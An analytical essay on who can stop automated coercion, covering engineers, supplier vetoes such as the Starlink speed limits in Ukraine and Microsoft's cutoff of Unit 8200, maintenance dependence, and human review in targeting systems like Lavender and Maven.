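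Influence over a decision is also different from the ability to stop it. A designer who set a threshold last spring has affected who gets arrested this autumn, perhaps thousands of people. But if she has left the company, she can't prevent any of the arrests, so the ruler's dependence has not moved to her. Her successors have some leverage over the course of a year of repression, because they can refuse to retrain the model or retrain it badly.

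### The engineers as a palace guard

The political scientist Gunitsky argues that a ruler who automates to escape unreliable officials comes to depend on a smaller group of engineers whose work he can't evaluate. Gunitsky has developed this argument with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, and they call these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and later auctioned off the empire. Gunitsky is not reassured by the idea that programmers might hold some power over a dictator, though many people are.

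The engineers decide which information reaches the ruler and in what form, which threats the system flags, and whom the police arrest. They can change any of this without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky imagines a future version of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow. The ruler would learn of the march from intercepted messages and camera feeds that software had sorted. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could let the alerts arrive a few hours late. The Praetorian Guard brought down Nero in a similar way, by abandoning him for a rival. In Gunitsky's scenario, the engineers act against the ruler on behalf of another strongman, so the public gains only if the challenger is better.

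Gunitsky gives no example of engineers who have done this. His evidence is that regimes already treat such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin let tech workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months later, IT workers received waivers. A surveillance system needs only a few engineers, but a regime can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't quickly train others, so Gunitsky thinks it has to keep all of them happy.

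The Russian engineers' gains fit brokering much better than blocking. They got money and were spared the front, and nothing in the episode suggests that any of them used their position to protect anyone else. They may not even have bargained, since each person can emigrate alone, and doing so takes no organisation and little courage compared with defying an order. The Kremlin also had an economy to keep running, so its generosity doesn't prove that it feared for its surveillance systems in particular.

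### The case against a supplier's veto

The engineers in Gunitsky's story act covertly, but some people also object when a company openly writes limits into its contract with a democratic government. Thayer (2026) makes this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The institute had supported the US government in its dispute with Anthropic, and the statement criticises a 27 August ruling in the company's favour.

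Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and he agrees with the judge that invoking national security must not end judicial review. He objects to a company that makes itself part of the military's systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. According to the institute, a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

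A supplier's veto also makes operations harder to plan, because a commander has to know today which tools will work tomorrow. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president, and the company's next owner may have worse principles than the present one. A firm that can stop the army from shooting demonstrators can usually also stop it from defending a city, so anyone who wants a supplier to be able to refuse bad orders has to consider whether they would trust it with every other order.

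The argument depends heavily on the word "lawful", and it is most persuasive where independent courts decide what the law allows. The ruler who wants the square cleared can declare an emergency and have his judges approve it the same day. The crackdown is then lawful, and a rule against vetoing lawful operations would protect it. Even in a country with good courts, a ruling may come weeks after the shooting. Soldiers face the same difficulty, so many armies tell them to refuse plainly illegal orders. A supplier could in principle accept a similar duty, which would give it much less power than a general right to set conditions. Thayer's statement doesn't discuss this possibility.

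Thayer's distinction between declining to do business and holding a veto also affects timing. A company that refuses to sign a contract weakens the force slowly, if at all, because the government has months to find another supplier. A company that withdraws from a running system may weaken the force within hours. Thayer would allow the slow refusal but forbid the fast one, which is the only one that could affect a three-day crackdown.

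When the supplier is foreign, its government may really hold the veto. Gunitsky writes that most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems, so they will have to rent them. His example is a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will run under American law. The country's prime minister wants AI agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years. The US government has already made a supplier cut off access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

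Rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local following. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Gunitsky thinks rented AI may appeal to rulers for the same reason. But the Varangians stayed loyal because nobody else was protecting them, while an American company has the American government behind it. A ruler who rents AI from such a company may have less to fear from people in his own palace but more from the American government. That government could block his use of the AI, but his subjects can hope for such help only when it suits the government to give it.

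### Where the claims conflict

Taken literally, the claim that enforcers stay contradicts the claim that discretion moves. If a police officer can still decide not to make an arrest, the person who set the software's threshold hasn't taken over all of the officer's discretion. But both claims can be partly true at different steps in carrying out an order. Software puts a name on the list, and an officer may still deliberately fail to find the person at home. An order that needs cooperation from both the people who set the threshold and the officers is easier to stop than one that needs only one of those groups, so partial automation could leave a ruler with more intermediaries than before.

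The view that the new intermediaries are a danger also conflicts with the view that they are a protection. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about there being too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Thayer objects to a company being one of the parties whose cooperation is needed. A government could satisfy both men by requiring several officials, none of whom works for a supplier, to approve each use of force. This would offer little protection under a dictator, because he appoints all the officials, and a foreign company may be the only participant he can't dismiss.

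A supplier's power to shut down a ruler's robots becomes decisive only as automation removes the people who could enforce his orders without them. If he has dismissed his infantry, a company that shuts down the robots disarms him and can set its own terms. He can fall back on the infantry if he has kept it, as Iran's rulers fell back on guns and militias after cameras failed to keep people at home. Anyone who insists that police and soldiers will always do the enforcing therefore has little reason to fear software companies or to expect much help from them.

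## Who can stop a deployed system, and how quickly

A company can disable a ruler's machines only if it still controls something they need after the sale. A hosted service runs on the supplier's equipment, so the supplier can cut it off at once. Some software runs on the buyer's computers but needs regular updates or new data from outside. Other software arrives complete, and the state runs it without outside help. Hardware needs repair whatever software it runs.

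One weapon can involve all four kinds of dependence. An armed drone might rely on a rented satellite link, recognise people with a model that needs retraining, plan its route with a program the army owns outright, and need a new motor after fifty flights. The drone would be useless the same day if the satellite company refused to cooperate, but it might fly for another month if the mechanics refused.

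### A satellite link that someone else runs

Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a network of roughly 10,000 satellites that gives internet access to small terminals on the ground. 444's *Trump azt mondja, Musk visszaállította a Starlinket Ukrajnában* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how Ukraine's army uses Starlink to watch targets live, steer drones and pass messages between units. A terminal works only while the satellites accept its signal. SpaceX can set which terminals they accept, where, and how fast a terminal may be moving.

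Musk used this control in 2022, when he ordered a blackout in regions such as Kherson and Donetsk, saying he was worried about Russian escalation, according to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Watchdog Tells Lawmakers It Won't Investigate Starlink Slowdowns To Ukraine* (2026). That October he asked the Pentagon to start paying for Ukraine's service, which he said cost about $20 million a month. Novinky's *Pentagon nakupuje služby Starlinku pro Ukrajinu*, a Czech report, covers the 2023 contract under which the Pentagon took over payment. The Pentagon published no details of the contract, so outsiders couldn't tell whether SpaceX's earlier limits on battlefield use still applied. SpaceX continued to run the satellites.

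Russian troops also used Starlink, on terminals they had obtained through third countries. In January 2026 a Russian drone reportedly using Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* reports that by 31 January terminals moving faster than 90 km/h no longer got a signal, and that on 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced that all terminals not on a whitelist would be disconnected. Ukraine knew which terminals belonged to its own side, but it needed SpaceX to disconnect the rest.

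Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. The Insider expected Russia to struggle to find a substitute and to fall back on laying cables and old-fashioned telephone lines. Losing Starlink may not explain the whole advance, since Ukraine could choose when to attack. The cut-off weakened a large army within days but did not stop it. According to blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network*, Russia kept up its own offensive and its drone and missile attacks.

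Overnight on 14 October, Ukraine's own drones lost their connection if they were travelling faster than about 160 km/h, and millions of dollars' worth of them drifted until they crashed. These faster drones used Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The US government buys this service for Ukraine, but it runs over the commercial Starlink satellites, as the congressman Himes (2026) pointed out in a letter to Musk. Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* adds that Ukraine's receivers are the same as an ordinary household's.

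Nobody had warned the Ukrainians about the new Starlink speed limit. Units with connection problems learned of it when they contacted SpaceX's customer support, according to a source in Financial Express' *Elon Musk defends Starlink restrictions in Ukraine*. Their service arrangements, made through the US government, were due to run until May 2027.

Interceptor drones could no longer catch Russia's fast attack drones, and commanders cancelled some operations. On 24 October Ukraine reported stable connections above 400 km/h again, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). The limit returned in November, and by the end of the month Ukrainian military sources said it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, as Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* reports. SpaceX denied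 that anything had changed. If the Ukrainian account is right, a supplier has finer control than an on-off switch, because it can slow drones over one part of a country without affecting the rest.

It is still unclear who ordered the October limit. In the Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters story, two US officials and a Western official traced the order to the White House, but a senior US official said that the president had never made such a request. Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president decided Starshield's limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that the government could not direct a private company. Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* reports that CNN's sources also disagreed, with some saying that Musk had acted alone. The Pentagon's inspector general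 declined to investigate. On 2 December, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that SpaceX had cited a technical issue to Kyiv and that NATO could not tell who was responsible.

SpaceX probably applied the limit, whoever wanted it, because it owned the satellites and its support staff could explain the rule. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, made the same distinction when he told the BBC, "Technically SpaceX, politically - I don't know", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*. His forces could not overrule either the company or the American government.

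Six weeks after the first limit, Ukraine had no full substitute. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* describes how most crews of medium-range drones flew slower. They lost more drones to Russian fire and dropped connections, so they often needed more drones to hit one target. OneWeb, a European satellite network, is one alternative under discussion, but Fakti.bg's *Zelenskyy announces Starlink update* notes that nobody presents it as a complete or immediate replacement. Musk claimed that the front would collapse immediately if Starlink were turned off. He has an interest in saying so, and the speed limit doesn't test the claim, because it left the army's ordinary communications running. Zelensky said Ukraine was still intercepting about 70 per cent of Russia's fastest drones with the limit in place.

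The American government had used another hosted service against Ukraine in March 2025, and there was less doubt about who was responsible. It stopped sharing intelligence, and the satellite company Maxar restricted the images that Ukraine received through US government programmes. Zadorozhnyy reports in *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* that users had their access back by 12 March, the day after Ukraine and the United States held talks in Jeddah.

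Whoever controls a hosted service can use it to bargain as well as block, because they can restore it as quickly as they cut it off. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) recounts that the October limit followed reported American threats to stop sharing intelligence and to block arms deliveries unless Ukraine stopped bombing Russian oil refineries. If the threats and the limit were connected, the service was used as leverage. A soldier who refuses to fire has far less bargaining power, since his officers may have arrested him by the time he offers to reconsider.

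A ruler clearing a square in his own capital depends less on satellites than a drone pilot attacking roads behind enemy lines does. Even Ukraine steers most of its short-range drones by radio and some by fibre-optic cable. The ruler has mobile masts and cables on his own territory, and his police can reach the companies that run them. A foreign supplier would have much more power over him if it hosted the software that matches faces or assigns robots to streets, because he could not rebuild that software quickly.

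### The time it takes to decide

SpaceX's limit took effect overnight, but only because somebody had already decided to impose it. Microsoft took much longer to decide in 2025. That August the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on cloud servers rented from Microsoft. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the archive off Microsoft's servers weeks earlier, within days of the first article.

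Smith's announcement came seven weeks after the article, a delay that reflects how little a cloud company may know about its customers. Microsoft said it had not looked at the ministry's data and had relied on its own business records. SpaceX, by contrast, can detect a terminal's speed and location, so it can write a rule in advance and apply it to every drone. But a drone over a square looks much the same to a satellite company whether it is guiding ambulances or picking out people to shoot.

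A little arithmetic shows how much the delay matters. Suppose an order lasts T days. The supplier takes d days to find out what is happening and refuse, the refusal takes another e days to have an effect, and the ruler has a working substitute s days after the refusal. The force is then weaker for this share of the order:

(min(T, d + s) − (d + e)) / T, or zero where that comes out negative.

If a supplier has decided in advance to refuse (d = 0), its refusal takes effect at once (e = 0), and the ruler needs 90 days to replace it (s = 90), the refusal affects all of a three-day crackdown and about 25 per cent (90/365) of a year of repression. If the supplier takes 50 days to decide, roughly as Microsoft did, the refusal affects none of the crackdown but still affects about 25 per cent of the year. If the ruler expected the refusal and has already moved his data, s is zero and the refusal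 affects none of the year either. The formula measures how long the force is weaker but not by how much, and for Ukraine's drones the difference was in speed.

A supplier that wants any influence over a crackdown therefore has to decide before the crackdown starts. It could write a limit into the contract and have its engineers build the limit into the service. But the ruler would learn of the limit from the contract, and he could choose another supplier or wait until he had his own system.

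### Software that needs updates

If whoever issues updates refuses to supply them, software running on the user's own machines keeps working. The refusal matters only once the installed version is out of date.

A 2025 attack on a Russian supplier shows the difference between losing updates and losing the software. Russian troops fly many civilian drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in 2022. Russian programmers wrote custom firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, to remove DJI's restrictions and make the drones harder to detect. Workshops load it from terminals connected to the programmers' servers. In July 2025, hackers reportedly broke into those servers and disabled the distribution system. The programmers said that drones already carrying the firmware were safe to fly.

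Outsiders know about the attack mainly from the programmers' own statements, and the programmers had good reason to play down the damage. But it is plausible that losing the servers would keep newly bought drones in the workshop while the drones already at the front kept flying. A programmer who refused to run the servers would hold up new drones in the same way, until somebody copied the firmware onto another server. The case also shows how users can get around a manufacturer that does not want their business. They bought DJI's drones through other channels and replaced its software with their own.

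Armed forces that fly the American F-35 fighter depend on the United States for both data and parts. Laboratories in the United States prepare the aircraft's mission data files, which help its sensors recognise enemy radars and missiles. A jet with old files still flies, but its pilot may not get a correct warning about a new missile. Users also draw spare parts from a shared pool that the United States manages.

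In March 2025, when the United States suspended aid to Ukraine, some European politicians and newspapers asked whether it could disable European F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that one existed. A seller would be unlikely to admit to having one, but nobody has published evidence of it. A switch would also be hard to use more than once, because every other customer would start looking for a different aircraft. Even without one, customers depend heavily on the seller for data and parts, though withholding these would take weeks or months to have an effect.

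Only the supplier that runs the shared pool of F-35 parts can cut off a single user. When Britain suspended some arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, it exempted F-35 components that went into the pool. The government argued that it could not keep those parts from Israel without disrupting the whole international fleet. A smaller country that makes one component can therefore stop one user's aircraft only by stopping everyone's, which it will usually choose not to do.

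A supplier can make updates work more like a hosted service by giving the software a licence that expires. If the machines stop working unless the supplier renews their licence every 30 days, the ruler would start his three-day crackdown the morning after a renewal. The supplier's next chance to refuse would then come almost four weeks after the crackdown had ended. Even if he started on a random date, the licence would have only about a one in ten chance of expiring during the three days.

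### Software that the state runs itself

A supplier has least control when the state runs a complete copy of the system on its own computers. Anthropic, for example, could not access the models it had already deployed for the US military. The supplier can still decline to sell the next version, which is the slow kind of refusal that Thayer would allow.

This arrangement moves control to the state's own administrators, who hold the passwords, run the servers and install changes. If only one administrator can restart the system, she can stop a crackdown in an hour. A sensible ruler would give several administrators the same access so that any of them can be replaced, although each could still do some damage secretly. They also live in his country and probably have families there, which makes them easier to threaten than a company in California.

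Many states lack the skills to run the software on their own. The United States has more of these skills than most, and it has been trying to end its dependence on a hosted network. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, according to The Straits Times, and some of the American forces' Starshield services run on separate hardware. But SpaceX builds these systems too. Himes told Musk that the events in Ukraine called into question every contract the government had with the company, including those for systems the government would own. His worry makes sense if only the contractor's staff know how to run the satellites, because the government would still depend on them after buying the equipment.

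An isolated copy of a face-matching program will work for a three-day crackdown, but over a year the state must have its own programmers retrain the model or accept more mistakes. So a state that runs its own software still needs developers, but it employs them itself.

### Repair after the contractors leave

Afghanistan is the best test of what happens to a modern force when its maintenance crews leave. The United States had given the Afghan air force American aircraft, including Black Hawk helicopters to replace Soviet-designed Mi-17s that Afghan mechanics knew how to fix. Foreign contractors did most of the maintenance on the new aircraft. In its February 2020 agreement with the Taliban, the United States promised to withdraw these contractors along with the troops.

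The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited American spending in the country, passed on a warning from American military advisers in early 2021. They said that without contractors, none of the Afghan air force's aircraft types would stay effective in combat for more than a few months. The first effects appeared in SIGAR's quarterly report of July 2021. In June only 39 per cent of the Black Hawks were ready to fly, about half the level of April and May. Readiness of the AC-208, a small armed propeller plane, had fallen from 93 to 63 per cent.

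A fall by half in a month equals a loss of about 2.3 per cent of the working machines each day, slightly more than the 2 per cent in the earlier illustration of a repair strike. The number of working AC-208s fell by about 1.3 per cent a day. At these rates, 93 to 96 per cent of the machines would still be working after three days. The rates are rough because they come from monthly figures and the contractors left gradually.

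The missing contractors were only part of the problem. The Taliban were advancing, and the air force was flying its aircraft well past the recommended maintenance intervals, so even a well-staffed workshop would have struggled. But a ruler facing a year of unrest would also work his machines hard, so the combination of heavy use and missing mechanics is a fair guide to what he should expect. Robots on city streets might break more often than helicopters, or they might be cheap enough to replace instead of repair.

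The American mechanics stopped working on Afghan aircraft because their government withdrew them, not because they refused. The Afghan government had few ways to replace them. American contractors coached Afghan mechanics by video call, but this was little help when a helicopter needed an overhaul. SIGAR found that the Pentagon had not expected the Afghan air force to be self-sufficient before 2030. Kabul fell on 15 August 2021, for many reasons besides the state of the aircraft, including the army's loss of the will to fight.

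### The crackdown and the year

| Kind of dependence | Who holds the control | Time to effect | The ruler's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Whoever runs the equipment, or can give that company orders | Seconds to hours | Another supplier, within days for stored data but more than six weeks for Ukraine's satellite link |
| Software that needs updates or data | The update authority | Weeks to months | Keep the old version, or rewrite it |
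| Software the state runs itself | The state's own administrators | Minutes if only one person has access, otherwise little effect until the software ages | Give several people the same access |
| Hardware that needs repair | Mechanics and parts suppliers | Weeks, or hours if people must change batteries | Spare machines, stocks of parts, new mechanics |

Maintenance crews probably matter mainly to the year of repression, while hosted services probably matter to both orders. A calculation with the earlier figures supports this. Suppose that losing a hosted service disables every machine at once, that a repair strike disables 2 per cent of the remaining machines each day, and that nobody is replaced within three days. Losing the hosted service would stop the whole crackdown. The repair strike would reduce the machines' working time by about 4 per cent, which the ruler could make up by sending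 a few more robots.

Over the year, the amount of work the ruler loses depends mostly on how long replacement takes. If he can replace either group in 90 days, he loses 90 days of work by the whole fleet when the host withdraws its service, and the equivalent of 49 when the mechanics strike. If he finds a new host in a week but can't train mechanics within the year, he loses seven days from the host's refusal and about 316 from the mechanics'. The Afghan case suggests that training can take many years, while Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive in days. Mechanics can therefore have more power than the software's host in a long campaign, although they have next to none in a short one.

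Unlike most hosted services, the satellites Ukraine uses are hard to replace. A government can rent storage from several companies, but very few organisations own thousands of satellites. A ruler who needs that network depends on it all year, not only during the three days.

The ruler can also prepare, because he chooses when a crackdown begins. He can charge the batteries, store spare robots, freeze the software at a version he has tested and copy his data to his own computers. But he can't store a live connection, so if he depends on one run by a foreign company, he also has to build a second network, which may alert the people he hopes to surprise. A ruler who orders a crackdown after being surprised by a crowd will have prepared less than a plotter.

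Preparation protects him less over a year. He would need parts for every kind of failure, mechanics to fit them, and developers to counter every new disguise. He would also have to predict months ahead what would break.

### Owners, companies and foreign governments

Musk's blackout in 2022 is the clearest case of one person stopping part of a deployed system. He had that power because he controlled the company, and an engineer with the same technical knowledge would not have kept it for long. His critics in the administration say he used it again in October 2026, while Reuters' sources say a foreign government used it through his company. In Microsoft's case, the company made the decision, after bad publicity and protests by its own employees.

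Most of the slower cases show the power of a foreign state. The American government withdrew the contractors from Afghanistan, and it manages the parts and much of the data for other countries' F-35s. Its power over hosted services also predates its quarrel with Ukraine. American administrations had asked SpaceX several times to turn Starlink on or off in various countries, according to sources cited in The Korea Times. Cutting off Russia's access to Starlink required cooperation between an enemy government and a company that had never agreed to serve Russian troops.

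No mechanic or programmer acting alone stopped a force in any of these cases. Published accounts of the October limit name a president, two cabinet secretaries and a chief executive, but they don't mention an engineer who objected or identify who entered the change. Technicians could have refused without the public hearing of it. On this evidence, though, control that moves from officers to the technical layer goes to the technicians' employers and commanders.

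A foreign government can restrain a ruler only if he gets his machines or services from abroad. If an American president sent American machines into a public square, no foreign government could order his suppliers to stop serving him, so the companies would have to refuse him on their own.

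## How much the people in targeting cells still decide

A targeting cell has to act every time a ruler's machines get a new target, whereas a company that can shut the machines down may never have to decide whether to do so. If the machines fire only at approved targets, the cell's staff could stop them within minutes by refusing approval. This power depends on what the staff can see, how long they have to look, and whether someone else can approve the target instead.

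### From data to an approved target

The software in a targeting cell nominates targets by marking objects in images, as Maven does, or by scoring people. An analyst checks each nomination and a commander approves the strike. Maven sends each request up the chain of command, as Probasco describes, and later returns the results to analysts who assess the damage.

The analyst can reject a nomination, but other people have made more important choices before he sees it. They have picked the data used to train the software to recognize an enemy and set the score at which a person becomes a target. They may also have decided how many bystanders a strike is allowed to kill.

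### Lavender

The most detailed account of such cells at work is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which covers Israel's bombing of Gaza after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to find targets. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

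In earlier wars, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior. An officer had to check the evidence that a man was senior, find out where he lived and confirm he was there. Several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the same officers' accounts from the *Guardian*. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so Lavender mostly did work that nobody had done before.

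About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's nominations by hand and found 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, this check would not reveal the mistake.

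Earlier choices about training data and score thresholds had a much larger effect. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians who used their phones in similar ways. On days with too few targets, B. said, the cell attacked people with lower scores. At its peak, Lavender's list held 37,000 names.

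The army also set in advance how many civilians it would accept killing in a strike on a junior militant. One officer said the limit was 15, and another said 20. When the army lowered it to five, B. found it very hard to attack, because a family at home was enough to rule out a strike. The army's limit prevented strikes that B.'s own check would have allowed. The army later raised the limit again.

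Low-ranking officers had plenty of discretion to increase the bombing. One of them, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. An officer who wanted fewer attacks had no equally easy way to reduce them. Another source said that if one strike did not go ahead, the staff moved on to the next target, and 36,000 more were waiting.

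The officers said the mass bombing of junior militants had stopped by the time they spoke to the magazine. They attributed this to American pressure and the wish to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon, not to objections from analysts.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said the military used no AI to identify militants. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

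Part of the disagreement may come from a gap between rules and practice, since staff under pressure can cut an independent examination to 20 seconds. The denial that the software predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff then "determine the threshold" for an attack, though he insisted that people make the final decisions.

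The 20-second figure is less certain. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the magazine's claims without access to the military's systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to dispute using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding shows why careful checks were necessary, but the evidence for how long they took is the testimony of a few people about the first months of one war.

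### What an analyst can notice in 20 seconds

At 20 seconds each, one person clears 180 nominations an hour. At ten minutes each, the same person clears six.

Suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong, as in the Israeli sample, and that an analyst who looks at a wrong one for t minutes notices the mistake with probability

1 − e^(−t/5).

Under the formula, each extra minute of checking catches the same share of the mistakes still unnoticed. The 5 is invented, chosen to make a ten-minute check good but imperfect. The analyst has about a 6 per cent chance of noticing a mistake in 20 seconds and about an 86 per cent chance in ten minutes. The hurried analyst receives 18 wrong nominations an hour, notices one and approves the other 17. The careful analyst approves a wrong nomination about every 12 hours.

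Extra time helps only if evidence of a mistake is available to the analyst. Someone who listens to a recording for ten minutes may still not discover that someone else now has the phone. Unlike a soldier in the square, he also cannot see the person he is approving as a target.

More time to review each target might not have led to more refusals in Gaza, because an angry analyst might have used it to look for reasons to approve. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Every officer +972 interviewed said the massacres of 7 October had greatly influenced the army's rules on when to fire.

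An army could spend longer on each check if it chose to. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list would take about 6,200 hours, or one 40-hour week for 154 analysts. One of the magazine's sources defended the quick checks by saying that junior militants were not worth the manpower.

Quick checks also make analysts easier to replace. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,000 of them in less than six hours, so a ruler with 1,000 targets a day needs only one willing analyst. If each check takes ten minutes, he needs 21 of them working eight-hour shifts.

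Joint approval, in which several people must all agree, gives objectors more power. If each person independently has a one-in-ten chance of objecting to a given target, one approver will stop 10 per cent of the targets and a panel of five will stop about 41 per cent. Israel's older procedure, which included discussions and a legal adviser, was closer to a panel.

### More targets or more thought

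The US Army corps that Probasco studied had only about 20 people in its targeting cell. Army leaders hoped Maven would enable a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chose and those it dismissed, though this was still an aspiration in 2024. If one person handled each decision and all 20 people did nothing else, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each. If only five of them checked targets while the others watched the map, talked to pilots and assessed damage, the average would fall to 18 seconds.

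By 2026 the American military was using Maven in war, and people still had to approve what the software found. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up these decisions without making them less careful. Drew Cukor, a retired marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

If software did all of the collecting, the same staff could think about each target 33 times as long, or handle 33 times as many targets with no more thought for each. According to CSIS, the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before Maven, which suggests that commanders used at least some of the saved time to strike more targets.

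A single reviewer working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, but ten reviewers on duty at a time would have had more than 14 minutes. CSIS doesn't say how many people reviewed the targets, and planners may have prepared many of them before the war began, so the total isn't evidence that anyone rushed.

The time available for review could still shrink. In Manson's book, which CSIS quotes, an anonymous official at the US agency that handles satellite imagery says language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. Faster nominations create a need for faster approvals, as +972 Magazine noted in Israel's case. The commander then has to add reviewers, shorten the checks or leave nominations waiting.

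Although targeting cells have become smaller, the total number of people using Maven appears to have grown. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, based on the contractor's claims about growth. Most of them presumably have no authority to approve a strike. But they already know the software, so an army that wanted to replace a cell of 20 would have many trained people to choose from.

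### What happened to police jobs in China

The best-documented system for domestic coercion is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use to watch the population of Xinjiang, in western China. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines a copy of the phone app that connects officers to the platform. The organisation had a security firm reverse-engineer the app to learn what officers are told to do. The copy dates from November 2017, and the investigators did not connect to the central system, so the evidence concerns officers' instructions more than their behaviour.

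The platform flags people who use more electricity than normal, drive a car registered to someone else or leave their home district without permission. Much of it appears to run on simple rules like these. When it flags someone, it sends an officer an "investigative mission" with the person's details and a form to complete. The officer visits or questions the person, checks their phone for any of 51 suspicious internet tools, and records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation.

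An officer could protect someone by reporting that nothing was wrong, but the app logs his location when he submits information, scores his performance and lets his superiors monitor him. The authorities in Xinjiang also detain officials they consider disloyal, and the danger is greatest for those from ethnic minorities. A lenient report stays on record, and a later alert about the same household could expose it. A policeman without such an app ran less risk when he claimed that he had knocked and found nobody at home.

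This system has not saved the state much labour. Since 2014 the authorities in Xinjiang have sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit people's homes and gather information. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red to keep up with the tasks the platform generated. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so much work, though they might later automate more of the information gathering.

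Elsewhere, software does seem to have reduced the need for recruits. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of unrest across China with records of what local police agencies bought. Agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer police staff, and their jobs shifted towards skilled desk work that goes with the technology. The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Because places with more unrest buy more AI, the economists isolated its effect by looking at weather that tends to bring people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

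Lower hiring does not necessarily mean a smaller force, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their result is compatible with what happened in Xinjiang. A camera can recognise a face in the street without human help, but the authorities have to send someone to ask how a family prays or why a cousin went abroad.

The change in jobs may matter more to a ruler than the number of staff. A recruit who would have stood in a line facing demonstrators now sits at a screen, or the agency never hires him. In the line he might have refused to beat a neighbour, whereas at the screen he would refuse by ignoring an alert. Hiring records don't show how often people in either job refuse.

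### The refusals in Unit 8200

Open refusal is rare among intelligence staff, but it happened in Unit 8200, whose phone-call archive led Microsoft to withdraw services. In September 2014, shortly after an earlier war in Gaza, 43 of the unit's reservists said in a public letter that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. They objected to surveillance of people uninvolved in violence and to using private information to pressure Palestinians into becoming informers. The army rejected the accusations and later dismissed the signatories from reserve duty.

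In April 2025 about 250 of the unit's veterans and reservists signed another letter, calling for the return of Israeli hostages from Gaza even if that meant ending the war. They were protesting government policy, not collectively refusing to work, and Israel expanded its ground offensive the following month.

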